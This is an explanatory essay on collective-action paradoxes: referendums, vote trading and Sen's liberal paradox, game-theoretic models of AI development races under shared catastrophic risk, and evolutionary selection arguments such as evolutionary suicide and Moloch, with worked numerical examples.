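The same thing can happen in a referendum. Suppose three people vote on whether their town should build a park, a school and a theatre. The town can afford any two of them, but all three would bankrupt it.

| | Park | School | Theatre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

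Each ballot shows that voter's favourite combination. The result is to build everything, which all three voters rank last, below building nothing. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) showed that voting this way can produce an outcome that every voter ranks last. This happens because the voters' preferences aren't separable, meaning that whether they want the theatre depends on whether the park and the school are built.

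Voting in sequence solves this problem. If the town announces the results for the park and the school before it votes on the theatre, all three voters will reject the theatre. The last vote is a choice between two complete outcomes, so voters won't choose an outcome that they all rank last. *A problem with referendums* adds that legislatures are better suited than referendums to voting in sequence and to trading votes, which can also prevent this outcome.

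When all the votes happen at once, voters have to guess how the others will vote. Each project passed by a single vote, so voter 1 could have prevented this outcome by voting against the park if he had known the other votes. Ahn and Oliveros (2010) call this a political exposure problem in *Combinatorial Voting*. A ballot could instead list every combination of proposals, but three proposals make eight combinations and ten make 1,024.

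According to *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains*, voters who decide issues one at a time and look ahead as they vote can still end up with an outcome worse for all of them than almost every alternative.

Separable preferences are not enough either. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) gives the example of three voters who elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. Parties A and B each have one candidate for each post. The table shows which party's candidate each voter prefers for each post, with the post that matters most to that voter in bold.

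| | Sheriff | Judge | Fire chief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | **B** | A | A |
| Voter 2 | A | **B** | A |
| Voter 3 | A | A | **B** |

Party A wins every post by two votes to one. Suppose each voter values getting their preferred candidate at 3 in the post they care about most and at 1 in each of the others. Each voter then gets 2 from the three A candidates but would have got 3 from the three B candidates. No voter can do better by voting differently. Voter 1 gains 1 by voting for A's judge, but voter 2 loses 3 as a result.

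The only way of counting these ballots that never elects a dominated team is a dictatorship, in which one voter picks the winner of every post. Benoît and Kornhauser showed this for methods that fill each post using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that post. The result requires at least two candidates for every post, and either at least three posts or two posts with at least three candidates for one of them.

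This is because the ballots leave out how much each post matters. If the three voters valued every post equally, at 1 each, they would cast the same ballots, but the A team would give each voter 2 and the B team would give each voter 1.

Majority voting cannot produce a team that every voter wanted to avoid when there are two posts, two candidates for each and an odd number of voters. The majorities for the two winners must have at least one voter in common, and that voter gets her favourite team. But in another example from Benoît and Kornhauser, with three candidates for each post, the candidates with the most votes form a team that every voter ranks seventh out of the nine possible teams.

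### When everyone trades votes

Legislators often vote for a bill they don't much like in return for help with one they care about. In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that such trades improve outcomes because they take account of how strongly people feel. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that each trade can help the two traders even though all the trades together leave everybody worse off.

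Suppose three towns each have one representative in an assembly, and each town wants two local projects. A project is worth 7 to its own town and costs each of the three towns 3 in taxes. Without trading, every project fails by two votes to one. If two towns each agree to support one of the other's projects, both projects pass. Each of those two towns gains 7 and pays 6, and the third town pays 6 for nothing. Now let each pair of towns make one such trade:

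| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| After 1 and 3 trade | 2 | −5 | −5 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Both traders gain 1 from each trade, but each of the three towns ends up 4 worse off than if nobody had traded. A town that refused to trade while the other two went ahead would lose 6. A final vote on each project wouldn't help, because the traded votes would still pass it.

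Riker and Brams concluded that occasional vote trading probably does good and systematic trading may do harm. Their result depends on limiting each trade to two people. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) let groups of any size trade, including everyone at once. They proved that trading can always reach a point where no group wants to trade again, and that no other outcome is better for every voter than the one reached there. In the example, all three towns could agree to hand back their votes and cancel the projects.

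But an outcome that isn't dominated can still be very unfair. If towns 1 and 2 had supported both of each other's projects from the start, each would have gained 2 and town 3 would have lost 12. Town 3 could not then have offered either of them a better deal. No other outcome is better for all three, although together they lose 8.

Vote trading can also hurt a group on balance without hurting everyone in it. In *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, Jones (2024) modelled small committees whose members don't know what their trading partners want. Trades usually lowered the sum of the members' payoffs, because they overrode the majority. The exceptions depended on how strongly members felt about each issue.

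### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that people can also end up with a dominated outcome just by making their own private choices. His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, here called Prue and Len. Prue would prefer that nobody read it, but she would rather read it herself than let Len enjoy it. Len would most like Prue to read it, because he thinks it would do her good. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

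If Prue and Len each decide whether to read the book themselves, Len will read it and Prue won't, although both would rather Prue read it than Len. Sen proved that no method of choosing can work for all preferences if it must respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter.

If there are two copies, Prue and Len are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that reading the book costs Prue 1 and Len's reading it costs her 2, while Len gains 1 from reading it and 2 if Prue reads it. Prue's payoff comes first:

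| | Len doesn't read it | Len reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prue reads it** | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **Prue doesn't read it** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

Prue does better by not reading and Len does better by reading, whatever the other does. Prue therefore gets −2 and Len gets 1, when they could have had −1 and 2. Both do worse than they could have, but only Prue is worse off than if neither had read it.

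They could sign a contract in which Prue promises to read the book and Len promises not to. But each would want to break it in private, and somebody would have to watch what they read to enforce it. Sen concluded instead that a preference shared by everyone shouldn't always prevail. On this view, Len's reading is none of Prue's business, so her wishes about it shouldn't count.

### Does this happen in real votes?

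It is hard to show that a real assembly has chosen something that all its members like less than another option. Ballots don't reveal complete rankings, and Benoît and Kornhauser accept that in an election with thousands of voters, nearly every possible result will be somebody's favourite. They make an exception for bodies such as the US House of Representatives, whose 435 seats can be filled in far more ways than there are voters.

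Laboratory groups sometimes reach dominated outcomes. *Vote trading* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1980) reports 18 trials in which small groups could make binding deals. In nine, the subjects first traded their way to a dominated outcome, and in five of those nine they later replaced it with an efficient one. There was little sign of the problem when deals weren't binding. A binding agreement would help both players in a prisoner's dilemma, but here binding deals also let some members make the others worse off.

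Casella and Palfrey cite evidence that members of the US Congress traded votes on farm bills, though vote trading doesn't by itself mean that everyone lost. Riker and Brams had in mind cases such as the American tariff law of 1930. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider found that the law protected so many industries that it no longer favoured the few thought to deserve help. This resembles the towns' six projects, but a member of Congress would still have been pleased with the law if his local factories gained more than his voters lost.

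Lacy and Niou report an Internet vote in which deciding issues separately led to one of the paradoxes they describe. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker note that the winners of separate races for president, senator and representative may form a combination that no voter chose. Similarly, researchers who examined California ballots from 1990 found no voter who had been on the winning side of all 28 proposals. This isn't very surprising with more than 268 million possible combinations, and a voter who lost on one minor proposal may have been happy with the rest.

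## Does a shared risk of catastrophe stop a race or speed it up?

A rival that loses one of Tullock's contests loses what it spent. Some races also risk an accident that would ruin the winner, the loser and everyone else. Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a bad enough accident would frighten the rivals into stopping. They have mostly studied this question with models of a race to build artificial intelligence (AI), and a small game shows why their answers differ.

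Two rivals can each race for a new technology worth 100 or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. If only one races, it gets the prize. If both race, each has an even chance of getting it. If at least one races, there is a 20 per cent chance of ruin, which destroys the prize and leaves each rival with a loss of *D*.

A rival that races alone therefore expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*D*, and the rival that holds back expects −0.2*D*. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2*D*.

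| Cost of ruin, *D* | Each, if both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Kind of game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | −20 | Racing pays both |
| 300 | −20 | 20 | −60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | −160 | −120 | −200 | Assurance game |

When *D* is 100, both rivals race and both expect to gain. When it is 300, they still race, but each expects to lose 20. When it is 1,000, each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The game changes from the first kind to the second at 200, and from the second to the third at 400.

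These figures are averages. Even when *D* is 1,000, four races in five end without ruin and leave the winner 100 better off.

A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for holding back here only if the rival might hold back too. Holding back is the better choice when the chance of that, *p*, is above 40/(0.2*D* − 40), which is 25 per cent when *D* is 1,000 and about 2 per cent when *D* is 10,000. But if the rival is certain to race, a player does 40 better by racing too, however large *D* is, because the expected loss from ruin is the same either way.

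### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. The EA Forum's *AI race* notes that the model fits any technology that mostly rewards whoever builds it first and can be built faster with fewer precautions.

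Suppose two teams are racing, and the leader's skill is 0.2 higher. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is a team's enmity, or how much it minds the other side winning. If the leader chooses care *s*, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will accept defeat only if *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*, so the leader can't be more careful than that and still win.

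| Enmity | The leader's care | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A team with a smaller lead has to take less care to stay ahead, and adding teams tends to put the best two closer together. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger, because a team that discovers a rival just behind it has a reason to drop some precautions.

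In this model, a catastrophe is never worse than losing to a hated rival, because both are worth 0 at full enmity. The model therefore can't show what happens as the catastrophe gets worse.

### The argument that a bigger catastrophe changes nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two states in which the catastrophe can be any size, and concludes that its size doesn't deter either state. The states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*.

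Deploying first is worth (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.

Coming second is worth *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A state deploys if coming first is worth more to it than coming second. The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Each state is therefore willing to deploy once the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

For example, let *π* be 0.8, let *I* be 8 and let the loser get nothing. Each state is then willing to deploy for any prize above 10. But deployment is worth more than 0 only if the prize is above 85 when *D* is 300, or above 260 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect a loss. With a prize of 100 and *D* at 1,000, deploying first is worth −128 and coming second is worth −200. Raising *D* raises the higher threshold but leaves the lower one at 10, so the region grows.

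The cancellation is proved, but it depends on the second line's assumption that the other state has deployed, so neither state ever weighs deployment against a world in which nobody deploys. In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect peace, worth 0, so striking makes sense only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With the same numbers and *D* at 1,000, that threshold is 260 instead of 10, and it rises with *D*.

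Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes the end of a race already under way, when each side assumes the other is speeding up. An earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the Rand Corporation starts before the race, when both sides can still choose whether to join. They found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Both results appear in the opening game, where a larger *D* doesn't change the choice of a player who is certain that the rival will race but can lead a less certain player to hold back.

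Rivals may be wrong to assume that the other side is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the American government could start a race by assuming that China is already in one.

Tan's basic model also assumes that the technology is equally dangerous whoever deploys it. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger potential catastrophe gives it a reason to hurry. Coming first then adds a benefit of *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With *D* at 1,000, a state that puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent gains an extra 100 by going first, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds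 this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Rivals can't all be the safest, so some who hurry for this reason must be mistaken. The same formula can also favour waiting. With a prize of 100, a state that believed its own figure was 70 per cent and its rival's was 80 per cent would do better to let the rival go first.

### When one side's restraint makes ruin less likely

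In the opening game, a second racer does not increase the risk of ruin. If each racer instead has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing ruin, two racers raise the risk to 36 per cent, and each expects a payoff of 0.64 × 50 − 0.36*D*.

When *D* is 1,000 and the rival races, a player expects −328 from racing and −200 from holding back. If the rival holds back, the player expects −120 from racing and 0 from holding back. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so it requires no trust. When *D* is 300, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Racing alone is worth 20, but joining a rival that is already racing lowers a player's expected payoff from −60 to −76. When *D* is 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, although two racers could both expect a gain when a second racer added no risk.

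The threat of a larger catastrophe can therefore deter a player from racing even when the rival is sure to race, as long as the player's own restraint lowers the total risk enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and loses speed, but it can still win. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable and speed counts for a lot, a state that pauses while its rival races wins about 18 per cent of the time, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent.

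Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of catastrophe, *C*, in multiples of the value of a safe victory. They find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, a state pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in an assurance game.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the state in the lead pauses and the one behind races.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

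| | Both race if *C* is below | Trust decides if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but the result is less predictable | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

Unpredictability helps because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

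Subversion can occur only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader then does best to pause whatever the other state does. The state behind races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. If *C* were 4, the state behind would pause too.

The thresholds follow from the algebra, but their values depend on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. They describe the paper as a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control of AI is growing, and they cite opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up. But *C* is a ratio, so it stays the same if the catastrophe and the prize that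 governments expect grow in the same proportion. Tan is more pessimistic and thinks even a limited AI disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

The rivals discussed so far choose only once, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can go. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only if the more advanced firm goes beyond the level that this knowledge makes safe. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean staying level with the safe limit.

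Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year if both race, and by about 5 per cent if both slow down to keep pace with safety. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe does not depend on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety.

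| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | They race, and both do better than by pacing |
| 5% to 10% | They may race or pace, and both would prefer to pace |
| Above 10% | Pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not |

The lower threshold is the growth both firms give up by pacing together. The upper threshold is the growth a single firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is half a year's progress at 20 per cent.

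The risk in this model depends only on the more advanced firm. If the firms are level and one is determined to race, as in Tan's model, the other can't make anyone safer by stopping. But if one firm is ahead and stops at the safe level, nobody faces any risk until its rival catches up. When the yearly risk is above 10 per cent, that safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up, even if its rival never slows down.

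In the middle range, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing, so it keeps racing. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would make both firms permanently safe. Such an arrangement can last because each firm knows that if it breaks away, the other will race for ever.

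Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Patience can also help, because a race that keeps getting further ahead of safety becomes more dangerous over time. But according to Tan, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner found that people facing a higher risk of extinction care less about the future and so invest less in reducing the risk.

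Fudenberg and Koh proved these results for a family of possible risks and profits, but didn't estimate which range today's AI companies are in.

They also considered firms that keep new systems secret for a while before releasing them, which lets a firm that breaks away build a lead before its rival finds out. Suppose the firms in the example discount future profits by 12 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 6 per cent, they can keep pacing as long as the delay is no more than about three years. At 5.1 per cent, the delay can be no more than about three and a half months. Below 5 per cent, no amount of openness would make them pace, and above 10 per cent, they can pace however long the delay is.

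Here information makes the race safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose a level of care once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much risk they take. When firms can respond, each also knows that the other will notice if it speeds up. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to finishing, but thinks a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

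### How much faster is a race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effects of competition using a model of three AI companies. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

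| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, with no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule makes all three labs do the same share of capability research, and Gan chooses the share that is best for the labs together.

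Gan took both numbers in the top row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the reward for arriving early so that racing labs would go at the scenario's speed. The top row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show what would follow if the scenario were right. If the race carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the unlimited common rule would cut that chance to about 4 per cent.

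That rule is also extreme, because it cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. The labs still finish because their computing power doubles every six months. Nobody has seen AI research at anything like that level, so the 69-month figure is more speculative than the 18-month one.

Racing labs go faster because a lab that slows down by a month reduces only its own part of the danger and makes its rivals more likely to win. The three labs together would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.0025. A racing lab would want a reduction about 33 times as large for the same delay. Most of that difference comes from the contest for the prize, though this is partly a result of how Gan fitted the model. At the 25 per cent risk level, the contest accounts for less than half of the extra risk, on average across two ways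 of calculating its share.

One lab can still reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If it slowed to the pace of the unlimited rule while the others were free to choose their own, the others would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it doesn't limit any company's speed.

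The risk also depends on the number of competitors. In Gan's model, two racing labs take 28 months and have a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four take 15 months and have an 81 per cent chance. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each extra lab brings its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

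Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are few of them, but above a critical number they race even though they expect to end up worse off.

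The opening game shows how such a number can exist. Suppose that *D* is 100 and the risk is 20 per cent however many racers there are. With *n* racers, each has an expected payoff of 80/*n* − 20, which is 20 for two racers, zero for four and −4 for five. The fifth racer still wouldn't drop out, because doing so would lower its expected payoff to −20.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a policy that gives each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number.

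### When the racers gain and only outsiders lose

A race can be bad for the world even when both racers prefer it to mutual restraint. When *D* is 100 in the opening game, each racer expects to gain 20. A third country that can't win the prize but would also lose 100 in a catastrophe expects to lose 20. Ten such countries would together expect to lose 200, while the two racers together expect to gain 40. Better communication or more trust between the racers wouldn't help these countries, because the racers would still choose to race.

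The same thing happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is below the lower threshold. The firms count only their own lost profits, and both earn more by racing than by pacing. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Gan's common rule also maximises only what the labs have at stake, leaving out both the harm to other people and what customers would lose by waiting.

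This matters a great deal when the player is a company. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, but a catastrophe could kill its owners, its staff and millions of people who never bought its product. *D* may be much larger for the people who run the company than for the company on paper, so they could lose from a race that looks like a good bet in the company's accounts.

Outsiders may also benefit from a race that goes well. If the technology led to new medicines worth 30 to each of the ten countries, each would expect a net gain of 4 (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100) and would have reason to welcome the race.

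### Would the winner really win that much?

Most of these models assume that coming first is worth far more than coming second. Rendall and colleagues cite several doubts about this. James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon give the loser the same technology. Even a brilliant weapon design is also of little use until somebody has bought the materials and built the weapon, which takes time.

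A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize in the opening game were worth 20 and *D* were 300, racing alone would be worth 16 − 60 = −44, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. But against a rival that is certain to race, racing would still be better by 8.

Sharing the prize can remove the incentive to race. In the example from Tan's model, with a prize of 100, neither state would want to deploy first if the loser could expect at least 45 per cent of the benefits. Gan proves a similar result for labs that publish every discovery immediately. None of them can get ahead, so they slow down to the pace of the common rule. But Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some of their research private. Spies might have a similar effect between states, but only if each side expects them to succeed.

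How hard rivals race depends on how much they believe the winner will get. A government that wrongly expects the first superintelligence to bring world domination will race as hard as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of this belief: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

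## What happens when competition decides which competitors survive?

The rivals in a race for AI choose how fast to go, but competition can also change a population whose members choose nothing, because those that grow faster make up a larger share of it every year. Biologists call this selection. It requires only that competitors differ, that their differences last, and that those differences affect growth or survival.

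Suppose two kinds of firm each start with half of an industry. The first reinvests all its profit and grows 10 per cent a year. The second spends part of its profit on something its people value, such as long holidays, and grows 5 per cent a year.

| Years | Size of the first kind | Size of the second kind | Second kind's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 24% |
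| 50 | 117 | 11.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 132 | Under 1% |

Nobody has to decide that long holidays are a mistake, and the fast growers needn't even know that the others exist.

A competitor can lose share and still be better off than when it started. After 50 years the second kind of firm is more than 11 times its original size and can pay for far more holidays. Its people end up worse off than before only if the total can't grow. If the rivals were farms on an island, the amount of land would be fixed, and a fall to a 9 per cent share would mean the second kind had lost more than four-fifths of its original land.

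The result also depends on when the second kind of firm spends. If it reinvested everything for 50 years and only then paid for holidays, it would still have half the industry at that point. A firm that aims to provide what people value is therefore penalised by selection only for spending on it during the race, and can avoid the penalty by waiting, as long as its goals are still the same 50 years later.

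### When selection destroys the population

In the firm example somebody wins. But selection can also favour a trait that eventually kills everyone who has it.

Suppose the animals in a group take turns to stop eating and watch for predators, but cheaters never watch. For simplicity, each animal breeds alone. The number of surviving young a watcher leaves is 0.5 plus the share of the group that watches. A cheater in the same group leaves 20 per cent more because it never stops eating.

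| Share that watches | Young per watcher | Young per cheater | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.5 | – | Grows until food runs short |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | Grows until food runs short |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.9 | Shrinks |
| 0% | – | 0.6 | Shrinks by 40% each generation |

In every generation, a cheater leaves more young than a watcher beside it. If cheaters start at 1 per cent of the population, they outnumber the watchers after 26 generations. The population begins to shrink soon afterwards, and a population of a million falls to a handful by about the sixtieth generation.

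Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams described a version in which larger animals outcompete smaller ones, so selection keeps increasing body size until the disadvantages of being large drive the population to extinction. In 2001 Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen showed that, in a broad class of models, evolutionary suicide can happen only if the population collapses suddenly. If numbers fell gradually, the last animals would have almost no rivals, and a trait that helps only against rivals would stop being useful. The cheaters in the example keep their advantage because the animals stay in one group no matter how few are left.

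In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published work in which they observed something similar in the laboratory with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When its cells starve, they gather into mounds, where some turn into tough spores and many of the others die. Some mutant strains make few or no spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal cells with one cheating strain at a time. They starved each mixture until it formed spores, fed the survivors so that they multiplied, and repeated the cycle several times, counting both types after each stage. The outcome depended on the strain. Some cheaters settled at a high share of the population and did it little harm, while others survived only after a crash in total numbers. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells lived, and in others all the cells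 died.

Cheating can destroy a population of real organisms, but it often doesn't. A closed laboratory culture is a harsh test, because in soil other cells could move in after a collapse. In a follow-up published in 2006, a cheating strain that couldn't make spores on its own produced a mutant that could, and the mutant outcompeted both the cheaters and the original cooperators.

### From bacteria to people

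Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applied this kind of reasoning to human society. In one of his examples, an island has filled up with rats, and the only ones that leave descendants are those that do nothing except compete for food and breed. Other examples include arms races, cancer and local governments that offer ever larger bribes to attract business. In a passage quoted by Language Log, he explains that he named the process after the god Moloch because imagining that someone is in charge makes it easier to see that nobody is.

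Alexander lists four things that hold the process back:

- Resources may be plentiful enough that nobody has to give up everything else to survive.
- Physical limits can make cruelty inefficient, as when badly treated workers produce less.
- Competition may reward something people want, such as good coffee at a low price.
- People can coordinate, through governments or otherwise.

He expects technology to weaken the first three. The third, for example, depends on a close match between what sells and what customers want. If a pesticide raised coffee yields but secretly made drinkers ill, growers who used it would undercut the rest.

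An earlier paper by the economist Robin Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), works out an extreme case in which colonists spread from star to star and each new star goes to whoever arrives first. Suppose a colony can launch 100 ships, of which ten survive to found new colonies. Another colony could use the same materials to build fewer, faster ships, and its descendants would pull ahead as long as at least one ship survived on average. Others could go further, until each colony at the front puts so much into speed that on average exactly one of its ships survives. The colonists at the front may never have wanted to live this way, but any who lived differently have fallen behind.

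Hanson's conclusion holds only if colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, no one can enforce claims to empty stars, and the fastest colonists have enough time to take over the front. It also applies mainly to the front. Most of space would lie far behind it, where his model allows for large regions with unused resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to human nature in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution". Music, humour and play may have spread partly because they once helped people attract mates and allies. If that advantage disappeared, people who spent time on them could lose ground to others who cared only about multiplying. In his most extreme case, minds running on computers would lose consciousness because it didn't help them compete.

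### Is competition ever that intense?

These arguments hold only if competition is strong, lasts, and keeps rewarding the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, replied that the real world mostly doesn't work this way. Coffee isn't regularly poisoned, kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, and most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy. He thinks people despair because they treat ordinary competition as if it were perfect, with many sellers of an identical product and prices that only just cover costs. In a perfect market, a firm has to make any sacrifice that would give its rivals an edge if only they made it, but most real firms can survive without going that far. The blog Nintil makes a related objection, that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish and that even 95 per cent selfishness would give a much happier result.

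Firms with a small disadvantage can keep a large share of an industry for a long time. If the second kind of firm grew 9.9 per cent a year instead of 5, it would still have 48 per cent of the industry after a century.

Mowshowitz's list is good evidence that competition hasn't yet destroyed most of what people value, but it doesn't show which restraint has prevented this. If it is spare wealth, the protection could be temporary. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that income per person can't rise for ever if there is a limit to what people can get from fixed resources, and that a growing population might then push it back towards subsistence. Birth rates have so far fallen in most countries as they got richer, which counts against this argument, though selection could favour groups that keep having large families.

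Assadi's other reason is that technology currently changes too fast for any one way of running a society to take over. Suppose that every 20 years a new technology reversed which kind of firm grew faster. The second kind's share would fall from 50 to 28 per cent and then recover. If technology stopped changing, whichever kind was ahead could keep gaining until the other had almost disappeared.

The number of generations matters too. A type that starts at 1 per cent of a population and leaves 20 per cent more descendants than its rivals will still be below 2 per cent after three generations, but close to 99 per cent after 50. Hanson's colonists travel fairly short distances and so go through many generations. *Space races: settling the universe fast* responds that colonists who travel much further at each step would go through few generations, and so predicts that competition among them would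 lead to different strategies.

Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) asked how much of an advantage pure expanders would have over neighbours who also want their colonies full of happy people. The advantage could be small, for the same reason that a patient firm keeps its share. Colonists who want happy descendants can expand as fast as anyone and build pleasant places to live once they have secured the stars. They lose out only if they have to provide for happiness before they expand, or if their descendants stop wanting it along the way.

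Mowshowitz himself makes an exception for artificial general intelligence and other very powerful optimisers, which he doesn't expect the usual restraints to hold back.

### Does competition between groups help?

A group full of cheaters may lose to a group with few. Take two groups of the animals that watch for predators, and let them breed once:

| | Before: watchers, cheaters | After: watchers, cheaters | Watchers' share |
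| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80, 20 | 104, 31 | 80% to 77% |
| Group 2 | 20, 80 | 14, 67 | 20% to 17% |
| Both together | 100, 100 | 118, 98 | 50% to 55% |

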